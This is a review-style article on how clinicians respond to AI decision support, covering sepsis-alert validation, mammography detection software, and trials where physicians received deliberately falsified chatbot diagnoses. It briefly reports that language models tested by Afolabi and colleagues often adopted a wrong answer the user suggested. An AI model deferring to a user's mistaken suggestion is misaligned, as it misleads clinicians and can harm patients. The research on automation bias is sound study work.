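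Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham in Boston without showing the scores to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. Under one of these definitions, the AUC for predictions eight hours ahead was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The researchers explain that nearly all intensive care patients are at high risk, which makes them harder to rank. No more than half the alerts were correct at any threshold.

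Neither study measured whether the new version improves survival. Dutta and colleagues mention an earlier before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after alerts based on Epic's model began. That study identified sepsis by billing codes, and staff looking harder for sepsis may have found milder cases.

### The same alert on different wards

A clinician who sees an alert wants to know how likely it is to be correct for this patient. For a group of similar patients, she can work this out from the model's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of patients with the disease:

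positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table applies the first version's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% to 1,000 patients in three settings. The middle row uses the prevalence at Michigan in the 2021 validation.

| Patients with sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value | Sepsis among patients without an alert |
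|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 7 | 167 | 4% | 13 of 826 (2%) |
| 66 (6.6%) | 22 | 159 | 12% | 44 of 819 (5%) |
| 200 (20%) | 66 | 136 | 33% | 134 of 798 (17%) |

A nurse who dismisses an alert will be wrong one time in 25 on the first ward and one time in three on the third. The alert roughly doubles the odds of sepsis in all three settings, so most of the difference comes from how likely sepsis was before the alert, which a clinician could have known. The absence of an alert is also less reassuring on the third ward, where one in six patients without an alert has sepsis.

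The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from ward to ward, but they often don't. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local training and broke down the results by age in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from Tufts Medical Center in Boston. They found that 14% of alerts about patients over 69 were correct, compared with 23% for those under 34. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%), so if sensitivity and specificity were the same for both groups, alerts about older patients should have been far more trustworthy. But the model raised false alarms for about a third of the older patients without sepsis and for fewer than 1% of the young ones. Its sensitivity was 62% overall, 67% in the older group and 35% in the younger one.

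A narrower comparison group resembles the doctor's patient more closely but provides less evidence. In the Tufts data, only 54 patients under 34 had sepsis, and the model flagged 19 of them. If the doctor also wanted to match her patient's ward and medical history, there might be nobody left to compare. Dutta and colleagues also note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, so the doctor can't read her patient's risk directly from the score.

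Tuttle and colleagues also found that the model performed much better when they evaluated it once per hospital stay than when they evaluated it hour by hour. For the per-stay analysis, they took the highest score of each stay, or the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began, and obtained an AUC of 0.86 with six false alerts for every correct one. For the hourly analysis, they checked at each hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, and obtained an AUC of 0.62 with 24 false alerts for every correct one. The hourly analysis is closer to clinicians' experience because they receive alerts during the stay. The drop may be smaller elsewhere. Dutta and colleagues, whose model had local training, found an AUC of 0.84 for predictions eight hours ahead.

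### Does experience correct misplaced trust?

Clinicians may not learn how far to trust a system just by working with it, because a fall in accuracy shows up only when someone compares many predictions with what later happened to the patients. The Michigan nurses did notice when the alerts multiplied, but they could see the number of alerts directly.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn that an AI was wrong if they saw the outcome of each decision immediately. They recruited physicians through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the responses of 223 after excluding 18 who had answered control questions wrongly. In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 imaginary patients with "Lyndsay syndrome", an invented disease, and could give each one a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly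 labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

The drug worked equally well whether the AI had labelled patients sensitive or insensitive to it. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The researchers took the difference, 50 points, as the drug's true effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled sensitive and 56% of those labelled insensitive. When asked afterwards how well the drug worked, they gave an average rating of 69.5 for the sensitive group, which was too high, and 51 for the insensitive group, which was almost exactly right.

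The second experiment, with 118 new physicians, used a drug that did nothing. Patients recovered 70% of the time whether or not they received it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "sensitive" patients and 37% of the "insensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, respectively. An average physician left about 19 of the 30 "insensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, yet on average the physicians still rated the drug moderately effective for this group.

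By steering the physicians' choices, the labels may have limited the evidence that could have shown the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated 27 of the 30 "sensitive" patients and so saw only three go without the drug. In the second, physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly, particularly for "insensitive" patients. This correlation is consistent with the idea that repeatedly seeing treated patients recover makes the drug seem to work, but it doesn't prove it.

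In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability detectably predicted how often they gave the drug. They rated its reliability after seeing all 60 outcomes, and the average rating was 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral point.

It is less clear how much of this is specific to AI, because neither experiment included a group of physicians who saw no labels or a group who saw labels from a human expert. People also tend to credit useless treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the labels explain the 20-point gap between the two groups in the second experiment but not the whole overestimate. In an earlier study by the same team, lay internet users showed the same pattern with labels that were not explicitly attributed to an AI.

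The task also differed greatly from hospital work. The physicians reported their own profession online, the disease was fictitious, and they had no clinical detail beyond the label. They could not draw on a medical history, an examination or earlier knowledge of the drug, any of which might have made them doubt the AI. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible in that position, since physicians learn to follow established protocols. But they argue that this could justify the treatment decisions but hardly the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians could have based on the recoveries they had just seen.

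In real practice, doctors have more reasons to doubt a recommendation, but the feedback they get is slower and less complete. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a false sepsis alert and the patient gets better, the recovery looks the same as if the alert had been right and the antibiotics had worked.

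## What happens when an AI that reads medical images is wrong?

Medical images allow a stricter test of clinicians' trust than sepsis alerts do. A biopsy, or a clear mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) a few years later, usually shows whether a woman had breast cancer at the time of an earlier scan. Researchers can therefore pick images that software misread and compare what radiologists decide with and without the software. Most of these experiments concern breast screening, in which radiologists and other trained readers use mammograms to decide which women to recall for further tests.

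### The first mammography software

R2 ImageChecker, an early computer-aided detection product, marked areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer. In one evaluation it marked about 90% of cancers, but it placed an average of two marks per case. In a British trial, Taylor and colleagues asked 50 readers to judge 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, once with the software and once without. On average, the software made no significant difference to the readers' sensitivity or specificity.

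The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers respond to these misses. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a new set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty were cancers, and the software had missed 20 of them. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the software's marks on a printout. Nobody told them that the software would miss far more cancers than in the trial.

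These readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% when readers used the software in the trial. To check whether the new cases were simply harder, the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same set without the software. Those readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| Type of case | Cases | Correct decisions without software | Correct decisions with software |
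|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| No cancer, false marks | 12 | 87% | 92% |
| No cancer, no marks | 18 | 88% | 94% |

The gap was widest for cancers that the software had not marked. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, judging by the comments of experienced readers who knew where to look. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded these, readers with the software still recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

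The table also shows that readers with the software recalled fewer women in every category, including women whose cancers it had marked correctly. These readers may have been more reluctant to recall women even without the software, which could explain part of the gap for unmarked cancers. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first.

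The readers also had some reason to find a blank printout reassuring. In each 60-case set of the original trial, the software had left 6 to 11 normal cases but only 1 or 2 cancers unmarked. In the new set, it left 18 normal cases and 9 cancers unmarked. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful.

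Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which an unmarked image could lead to an omission error. A reader might search it less thoroughly and never see the tumour. Or she might see something ambiguous and dismiss it because the software had not marked it, although its developers never meant the absence of a mark to count as a diagnosis. The researchers could not distinguish between these two explanations with their data.

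Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to the original trial to see whether its average result hid opposite effects. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without the software, and the skill of each reader by an index of unaided performance:

skill = sensitivity + specificity − 1

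Readers were scored on a scale from 0 (recalling women at random) to 1 (perfect). With the software, the 44 readers who scored below 0.65 found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six best readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with it (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

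The loss among the best readers is the more striking result but the less certain one, because it comes from six people and about 90 pairs of decisions, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the pattern. Readers picked for a high score also tend to do worse the next time, with or without software. In this trial, a reader's two recall decisions about the same case differed about 28% of the time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that such chance variation explains the loss, because the readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity.

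Results at population scale were worse than the trial's average. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites a study by Fenton and colleagues in which the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

### Wrong suggestions on purpose

An AI program can also propose a rating for the whole mammogram. Radiologists use the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) to rate how suspicious a mammogram looks. Category 1 means there is nothing to report, and category 2 means there is a harmless finding. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another scan after about six months. Category 4 is suspicious enough for a biopsy in most cases, and category 5 strongly suggests cancer. Category 0 is for incomplete examinations, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed.

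A mistake of one category can matter a lot or hardly at all. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, treats categories 1 and 2 as equivalent, and likewise 4 and 5, because they have similar consequences for the patient. Moving a patient from 2 to 4 may lead to a needless biopsy, while the reverse may leave a cancer untreated.

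In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The system suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It suggested the wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice | Average number correct out of 12 with wrong advice |
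|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The first two percentages for the inexperienced radiologists add up to almost 100, which is about what a reader would get by agreeing with the AI four times out of five, whether it was right or wrong. The very experienced radiologists were more selective. They agreed with the AI 82% of the time when it was right and at most 55% of the time when it was wrong, since they rated the rest of those cases correctly.

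The inexperienced radiologists were also more easily swayed when the AI suggested too high a category. Their average score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, these mistakes would lead to extra scans and biopsies for healthy women.

These percentages don't estimate how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. As Sánchez points out, the researchers simulated the AI, made it wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and ran the experiment without consequences for any patient. The radiologists also received advice for every reading, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged alone.

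Planted errors may also differ from real ones. If modern systems resemble R2 ImageChecker, they fail mostly on images that people also find difficult, where a radiologist is less likely to notice the mistake. The experiment could therefore make wrong advice seem more common and easier to recognise than it is in practice.

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* describes a later simulation in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. Automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the cases in which the AI gave deliberately misleading advice without an explanation, and the least experienced radiologists were again the most susceptible. This percentage is lower than the one Dratsch and colleagues reported, but the two are not directly comparable because Dratsch and colleagues counted correct ratings rather than cases of automation bias.

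Clinicians also defer to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice in uncertain cases.

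### Following the reader's eyes

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used real output, including mistakes, from Lunit's commercial AI system. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. A camera recorded their eye movements. The AI showed a mark wherever its suspicion score reached 10 out of 100. Of the 40 cancers, it marked 26 and missed 14. It also placed false marks on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

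For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. But with AI, the readers recalled fewer of the healthy women whose images it had wrongly marked. Their specificity on those cases rose from 21% to 39%, whereas blind deference to the AI would have lowered it.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of the normal cases. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked an area as suspicious. With AI, only two did, although the screen showed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The readers may have taken these low scores to mean "probably nothing".

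Eye movements can help separate the two explanations that Alberdi and colleagues proposed, because they show whether a reader who missed a tumour never looked at it or looked at it and judged it harmless. Eye trackers record fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the false marks, their fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes comments in which Taib and colleagues interpret the first result as reduced search and the second as a quicker, more superficial look at the marks. Correct suggestions did not change the readers' fixations.

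Readers' gaze changed much less than their decisions did. The fixation rate fell by about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Less searching may explain some of the missed cancers, but readers may also have seen something and dismissed it. The fixation rate cannot show whether a reader looked at the tumour before deciding not to recall the woman.

The order of the readings is also a problem. All ten readers worked without AI first, and no comparison group read the mammograms twice without it. If the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, their sensitivity would have fallen and their specificity would have risen, as they did. Alberdi and colleagues saw the same combination. A change in the readers' general threshold for recall could therefore explain both results, although the AI may itself have caused that change. The readers also had little experience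 with AI, and two-thirds of the cases were cancers, whereas in real screening fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer.

Researchers can also ask readers why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, gave their reasons. When they had changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly among the AI pointing out something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they had changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A study that counts only changed ratings would miss this influence on confidence.

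An earlier eye-tracking study found a more favourable overall effect of AI. Hall (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, another commercial system. With it, they looked longer at the areas that contained lesions, and their AUC was 4% higher, while sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change significantly. These averages show that AI can draw radiologists' attention to lesions, but they do not show what the radiologists did when Transpara was wrong.

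### False marks and missed lesions

In these mammography studies, readers were better at rejecting the software's false marks than at finding lesions it had not marked. This may be because dismissing a false mark takes far less effort than finding a missed lesion, as in colonoscopy. Readers who have seen many false marks also learn to discount them, but they seldom find out about a cancer that both they and the software missed.

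False marks can still cause commission errors, especially among less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (weak spots where an artery bulges outwards), once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were on harmless variations, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. For scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers, the number of lowest ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance. Very experienced readers gave the lowest rating 19 times both with and without AI.

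Experience may therefore protect readers more against the AI's false marks than against its missed lesions. The NHS readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. No experiment has compared the two kinds of error on the same images across levels of experience, and the aneurysm figures come from very small groups.

Another study suggests that readers can be more suspicious of an AI than of a colleague. Many screening programmes use double reading, in which two people assess each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI replaced the first reader. When the first assessment was wrong, the second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct final decision if that assessment came from the AI rather than from a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the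 AI had correctly identified.

Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it flagged too many healthy women. These false alarms may also explain some of the second readers' success. If false alarms made up a larger share of the AI's errors than of the human readers' errors, the AI's errors may have been easier to overturn.

The evidence covers only some kinds of imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during an ultrasound scan. Sonographers choose where to point the probe as they scan, so if the AI fails to mark an abnormality, that might affect which images they take as well as how they interpret them.

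The overall harm from lesions the AI misses depends on how often it misses them and how much its correct marks help. If an AI marks 90% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity falls by 32 percentage points on the other 10%, as in the NHS study, their overall sensitivity would fall by 3.2 points (10% of 32). To offset this, the AI would have to raise their sensitivity by about 3.6 points on the cancers it marks. Such a gain is plausible, and in a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, AI-supported screening found more cancers than standard double reading. Even if sensitivity rose on average, readers using AI would miss some cancers that they would have found without it.

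## What happens when a chatbot gives a doctor wrong advice?

Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram shows the radiologist where to look but provides little other information. A chatbot given a description of a patient may return a diagnosis, the findings that support it, reasons for rejecting the alternatives and a list of tests to order. The doctor has more to check, and because the parts of the answer support one another, a single mistake can affect all of them.

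In an invented example, a 60-year-old man arrives with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. He is sweating, and his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. The chatbot diagnoses a heart attack, citing his age, the pain and the sweating, and recommends drugs that prevent clotting. The findings it cites are all true, but it leaves out the difference in blood pressure, which suggests a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery. If he has such a tear, the recommended drugs could make the bleeding worse.

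A radiologist can at least see which parts of an image the software left unmarked, but a doctor using a chatbot has to go back to the patient or the notes to find out what it left out. She may not feel the need to check. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that a plausible diagnosis from an AI may make clinicians less likely to consider rarer ones.

The style of the answer may add to the problem. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, refers to a "fluency trap", and Sánchez considers it plausible that assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves. None of the studies in Sánchez's review tested this directly. Such a test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis either alone or with a full argument. The argument could make doctors more likely to accept the error, or less likely, because it contains statements they can check against the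 notes.

### Errors in three cases out of six

The main experiment on wrong chatbot advice is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2026. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, in person or by video. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, read recommendations for each case from ChatGPT (GPT-4o).

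The researchers left these recommendations unaltered for 22 of the physicians and inserted errors in three of the six cases for the other 22. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. The researchers randomized the order of the cases so that the physicians would not detect a pattern.

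For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, gave findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval in the preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
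| Accuracy of the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences are somewhat larger than the plain ones, which are 11.6 and 14.4 points.

The second row adds less to the first than it seems to, because the chosen diagnosis also counts toward the reasoning score. Its weight depends on the version of the scoring rules. The best diagnosis earned two points in the original plan, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), but 18 in the later registry entry, which was made before recruitment had ended. If a physician could also earn one point per diagnosis for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, a case was worth 30 points under the later rules, and the chosen diagnosis made up 60% of the score. It would have made up about 9% under the original plan.

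Using the later weights, the physicians' score on everything except the chosen diagnosis (the alternatives, the evidence and the next steps) works out to about 77% with unaltered advice and 69% with the errors. That drop is about half the drop in the accuracy of the diagnosis, so the planted errors seem to have harmed the physicians' final choice more than the reasoning around it.

Averages over six cases also understate the effect of an error on the case that contains it. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases in which both saw unaltered advice, the whole gap of 14.4 points came from the other three. In those cases, about 62% of the diagnoses would have been right with the errors and 90% without them, so the physicians would still have got most of the flawed cases right.

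NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never read the errors. The errors could not have misled those physicians, so the loss among those who did read them was probably larger than 29 points. If 70% consulted ChatGPT on each flawed case, the loss among them would have been about 41 points.

These estimates are rough because the group that received the errors made only 66 assessments of flawed cases (22 physicians with three cases each), and all the errors were in three vignettes. A trial with more physicians would measure the effect of these particular errors more precisely, but testing whether other errors are equally persuasive would require more cases.

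### Wrong advice compared with no advice

The preprint concludes that wrong recommendations degrade physicians' diagnostic performance by inducing automation bias. Performance was worse than with correct recommendations, not worse than without GPT-4o, which both of the study's groups had.

Either harm from the wrong advice or help from the right advice could explain the gap. If physicians working alone would have diagnosed 62% of the flawed cases correctly, the wrong advice did no harm on average, and the whole gap came from help the other group received. If they would have diagnosed 90% correctly, the right advice didn't help, and the wrong advice lowered their score by 28 percentage points. The registry entry describes the errors as identifiable, but this is the researchers' expectation. Testing it would have required a third group that diagnosed the same cases without a chatbot.

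An earlier trial suggests that part of the gap comes from losing the chatbot's help. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also from Pakistan, physicians trained to use LLMs scored 71.4% with access to one and 42.6% without it. The two trials' scores aren't directly comparable, because the participants differed and the cases or scoring may have too. But if physicians gain that much from a mostly accurate chatbot, a physician whose chatbot is wrong loses a good deal of help even if the errors don't mislead her.

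Wrong advice can also make clinicians perform worse than they would unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline. Cusacovich and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in simulated consultations, though it could have been due to chance. The loss in Qazi's trial was therefore probably due both to the lack of correct advice and to errors caused by the wrong advice, in unknown proportions.

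The distinction matters when a hospital decides whether to use a chatbot at all. If a doctor would have missed a diagnosis anyway, the patient is no worse off because the chatbot missed it too. To find out whether chatbots do more good than harm, the hospital needs to compare doctors who use them with doctors who don't, at a realistic rate of chatbot errors.

Qazi's trial had an unrealistic error rate, since half the recommendations in one group contained planted errors. If a chatbot made such errors in one case out of 20, and doctors responded to each error as these physicians did, their diagnostic accuracy would be only about 1.4 points lower than with a perfect chatbot. But AHRQ notes that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI model rarely makes errors, and then miss the few that occur. Each error could therefore do more harm as errors become rarer, although the total harm would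 probably still fall.

### What the scores measure

Like most experiments on AI advice, the trial recorded the physicians' answers but not whether or how they checked the advice. The registry entry describes the scoring rubric as specifically designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information, but it lists points only for correct answers. A physician who repeated the planted error would lose the same points as one who rejected it and made a different mistake.

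A shortage of time does not obviously explain the errors. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. In the earlier Pakistani trial, which allowed 75 minutes for up to six cases, participants took about ten minutes per case with or without an LLM. The physicians may still have stopped checking early, but most of them probably had enough time to continue.

The trial also provides little evidence about the value of training, because every participant had taken the course. The result shows that 20 hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating a chatbot's answers, did not fully protect physicians. Untrained physicians might have lost more points, or fewer if the course made participants more willing to consult the chatbot. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then show both groups the same errors.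 A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again used only trained physicians and varied whether they saw warnings.

The setting was also simpler than ordinary use of a chatbot. The researchers had to prepare the flawed advice in advance, whereas a doctor at work types her own question and can ask follow-up questions. These might expose an error, but they might also reinforce one, since the models that Afolabi and colleagues tested often adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested. Cusacovich and colleagues point out that most randomised studies of LLM diagnostic support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, so there is less evidence about advice given while a doctor is still questioning the patient.

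### Wrong information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information is known to have an effect like the one in the trial. On this view, the physicians might have done just as badly if the same wrong diagnosis had come from a colleague, a referral letter or a textbook. The trial would then show that doctors reason poorly from false premises, whatever the source.

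The trial by Qazi and colleagues provides good evidence that wrong recommendations lead to worse answers than right ones. It does not show that physicians defer to a chatbot more than they would to a person, because no group received the same errors from a human source. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, which supports the objection that the effect is not specific to AI.

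"Automation bias" can still be the right name, because the term doesn't imply that people trust machines more than colleagues. A doctor who accepts a chatbot's wrong diagnosis without enough checking shows automation bias, even if she would have done the same with a colleague's. The greater weakness in the trial's use of the term is the lack of evidence about whether doctors checked the advice enough.

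The objection is stronger when it comes to remedies. Changing what doctors believe about LLMs makes sense if they defer to the machine in particular. But if they are too ready to accept any well-argued diagnosis, a course about LLMs addresses only part of the problem, and training them to look for findings that contradict a diagnosis, whatever its source, might help more.

Even if doctors respond to a chatbot's wrong advice as they would to a colleague's, using chatbots can change how often they encounter wrong advice and how easily they recognise it. A colleague's mistaken belief affects the patients she sees or discusses, while a widely used model can give the same wrong answer to every doctor who asks a similar question. The chatbot's errors can also be harder to recognise, because it answers questions about the heart and the skin in the same assured tone, whereas doctors learn which colleagues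 to consult about each.

### Lower trust and frequent acceptance

In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, participants had to accept or reject each recommendation, so the results show more directly how often people accept wrong advice. The researchers recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through a paid online panel, and their professions were self-reported. Each participant read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and a recommendation. The advice was correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. GPT-4 drafted the cases and the advice, and a physician reviewed them. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation was correct and gained or lost ten points.

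Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and 568 of the 680 correct ones (84%). They made the right decision 66% of the time. Someone who accepted everything would have been right 48% of the time, and someone who rejected everything 52%, so the participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. These figures count 50 missing responses as rejections. If those responses are excluded, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations.

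The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the fifth. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, even after seeing that the AI could err. They showed no sign of getting better at rejecting wrong advice, although they received immediate feedback and the AI was wrong more than half the time. The later errors may have been harder to spot, however, so the feedback may still have had some effect.

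Before they learned whether each recommendation was correct, participants also rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The average of the three ratings was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations, after adjustment for factors such as case difficulty. Choudhury and colleagues conclude that people who trust wrong advice less will not necessarily reject it.

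Nurses who accepted wrong advice may not have sensed that anything was wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that individuals recognised errors before accepting them, and the average ratings could arise without anyone doing so. If everyone who accepted a recommendation rated it 5.5 and everyone who rejected one rated it 3, the acceptance rates in this study would produce averages of 4.25 for wrong recommendations and 5.09 for correct ones. That gap of 0.84 is close to the one the researchers found, even though nobody in this example accepts advice they distrust. To find out whether people overrode their own doubts, researchers would have to look at the ratings each participant gave to the wrong recommendations they accepted.

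This study also had no group working without AI. Participants never gave a diagnosis of their own, and the researchers did not intend to test whether they could. Some nurses may have accepted a wrong diagnosis because they did not know the right one, and reading the case more carefully would not have helped them. The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often physicians would accept wrong advice about patients in their own specialty.

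Participants accepted 49% of wrong recommendations when they had no time limit and 51% when they had 45 seconds per case. But the two conditions used different cases, and 25 of the 34 people with the time limit had more than ten years' experience, compared with 13 of the 34 without it. The greater experience of the group with the time limit could have hidden an effect of time pressure.

In an exploratory analysis, the gap between trust ratings for right and wrong recommendations was larger among participants with more than ten years' experience. This gap was smaller on cases that participants found difficult, which are also the cases where a clinician is likely to want a second opinion.

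## Do clinicians rely on AI too much or too little?

Rejecting correct advice can harm a patient as badly as accepting wrong advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six correct ones. Whether clinicians should defer to the AI more or less depends on how accurate it is compared with them and how well they can tell which of its answers are wrong.

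### Human and AI advisers

In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice did similar damage whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human, which suggests that clinicians don't defer to machines more than to colleagues. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less experience of reading chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight cases. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, by the same researchers, describes the dilemma behind the experiment. Physicians who distrust an AI won't use it, but those who trust it blindly may make medical errors.

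The participants did notice some difference in quality, since radiologists rated wrong advice 1.0 points lower than right advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also took about half a point off advice labelled as coming from AI, whether it was right or wrong, so their scepticism about AI did not help them tell the two apart.

A newer randomised experiment had a similar result. According to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. This doesn't show whether the physicians judged the advice well, because they should follow good advice from either source. Gaube's experiment is more informative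 about mistakes because the researchers knew which advice was wrong.

Clinicians therefore seem to defer to wrong advice from people as well as from machines. But an experiment that changes only the advice's label holds its quality constant, and in practice an AI may be much better or much worse than a human specialist. A clinician who trusts both equally will then rely too much on the worse one or too little on the better one.

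### Right advice that physicians did not use

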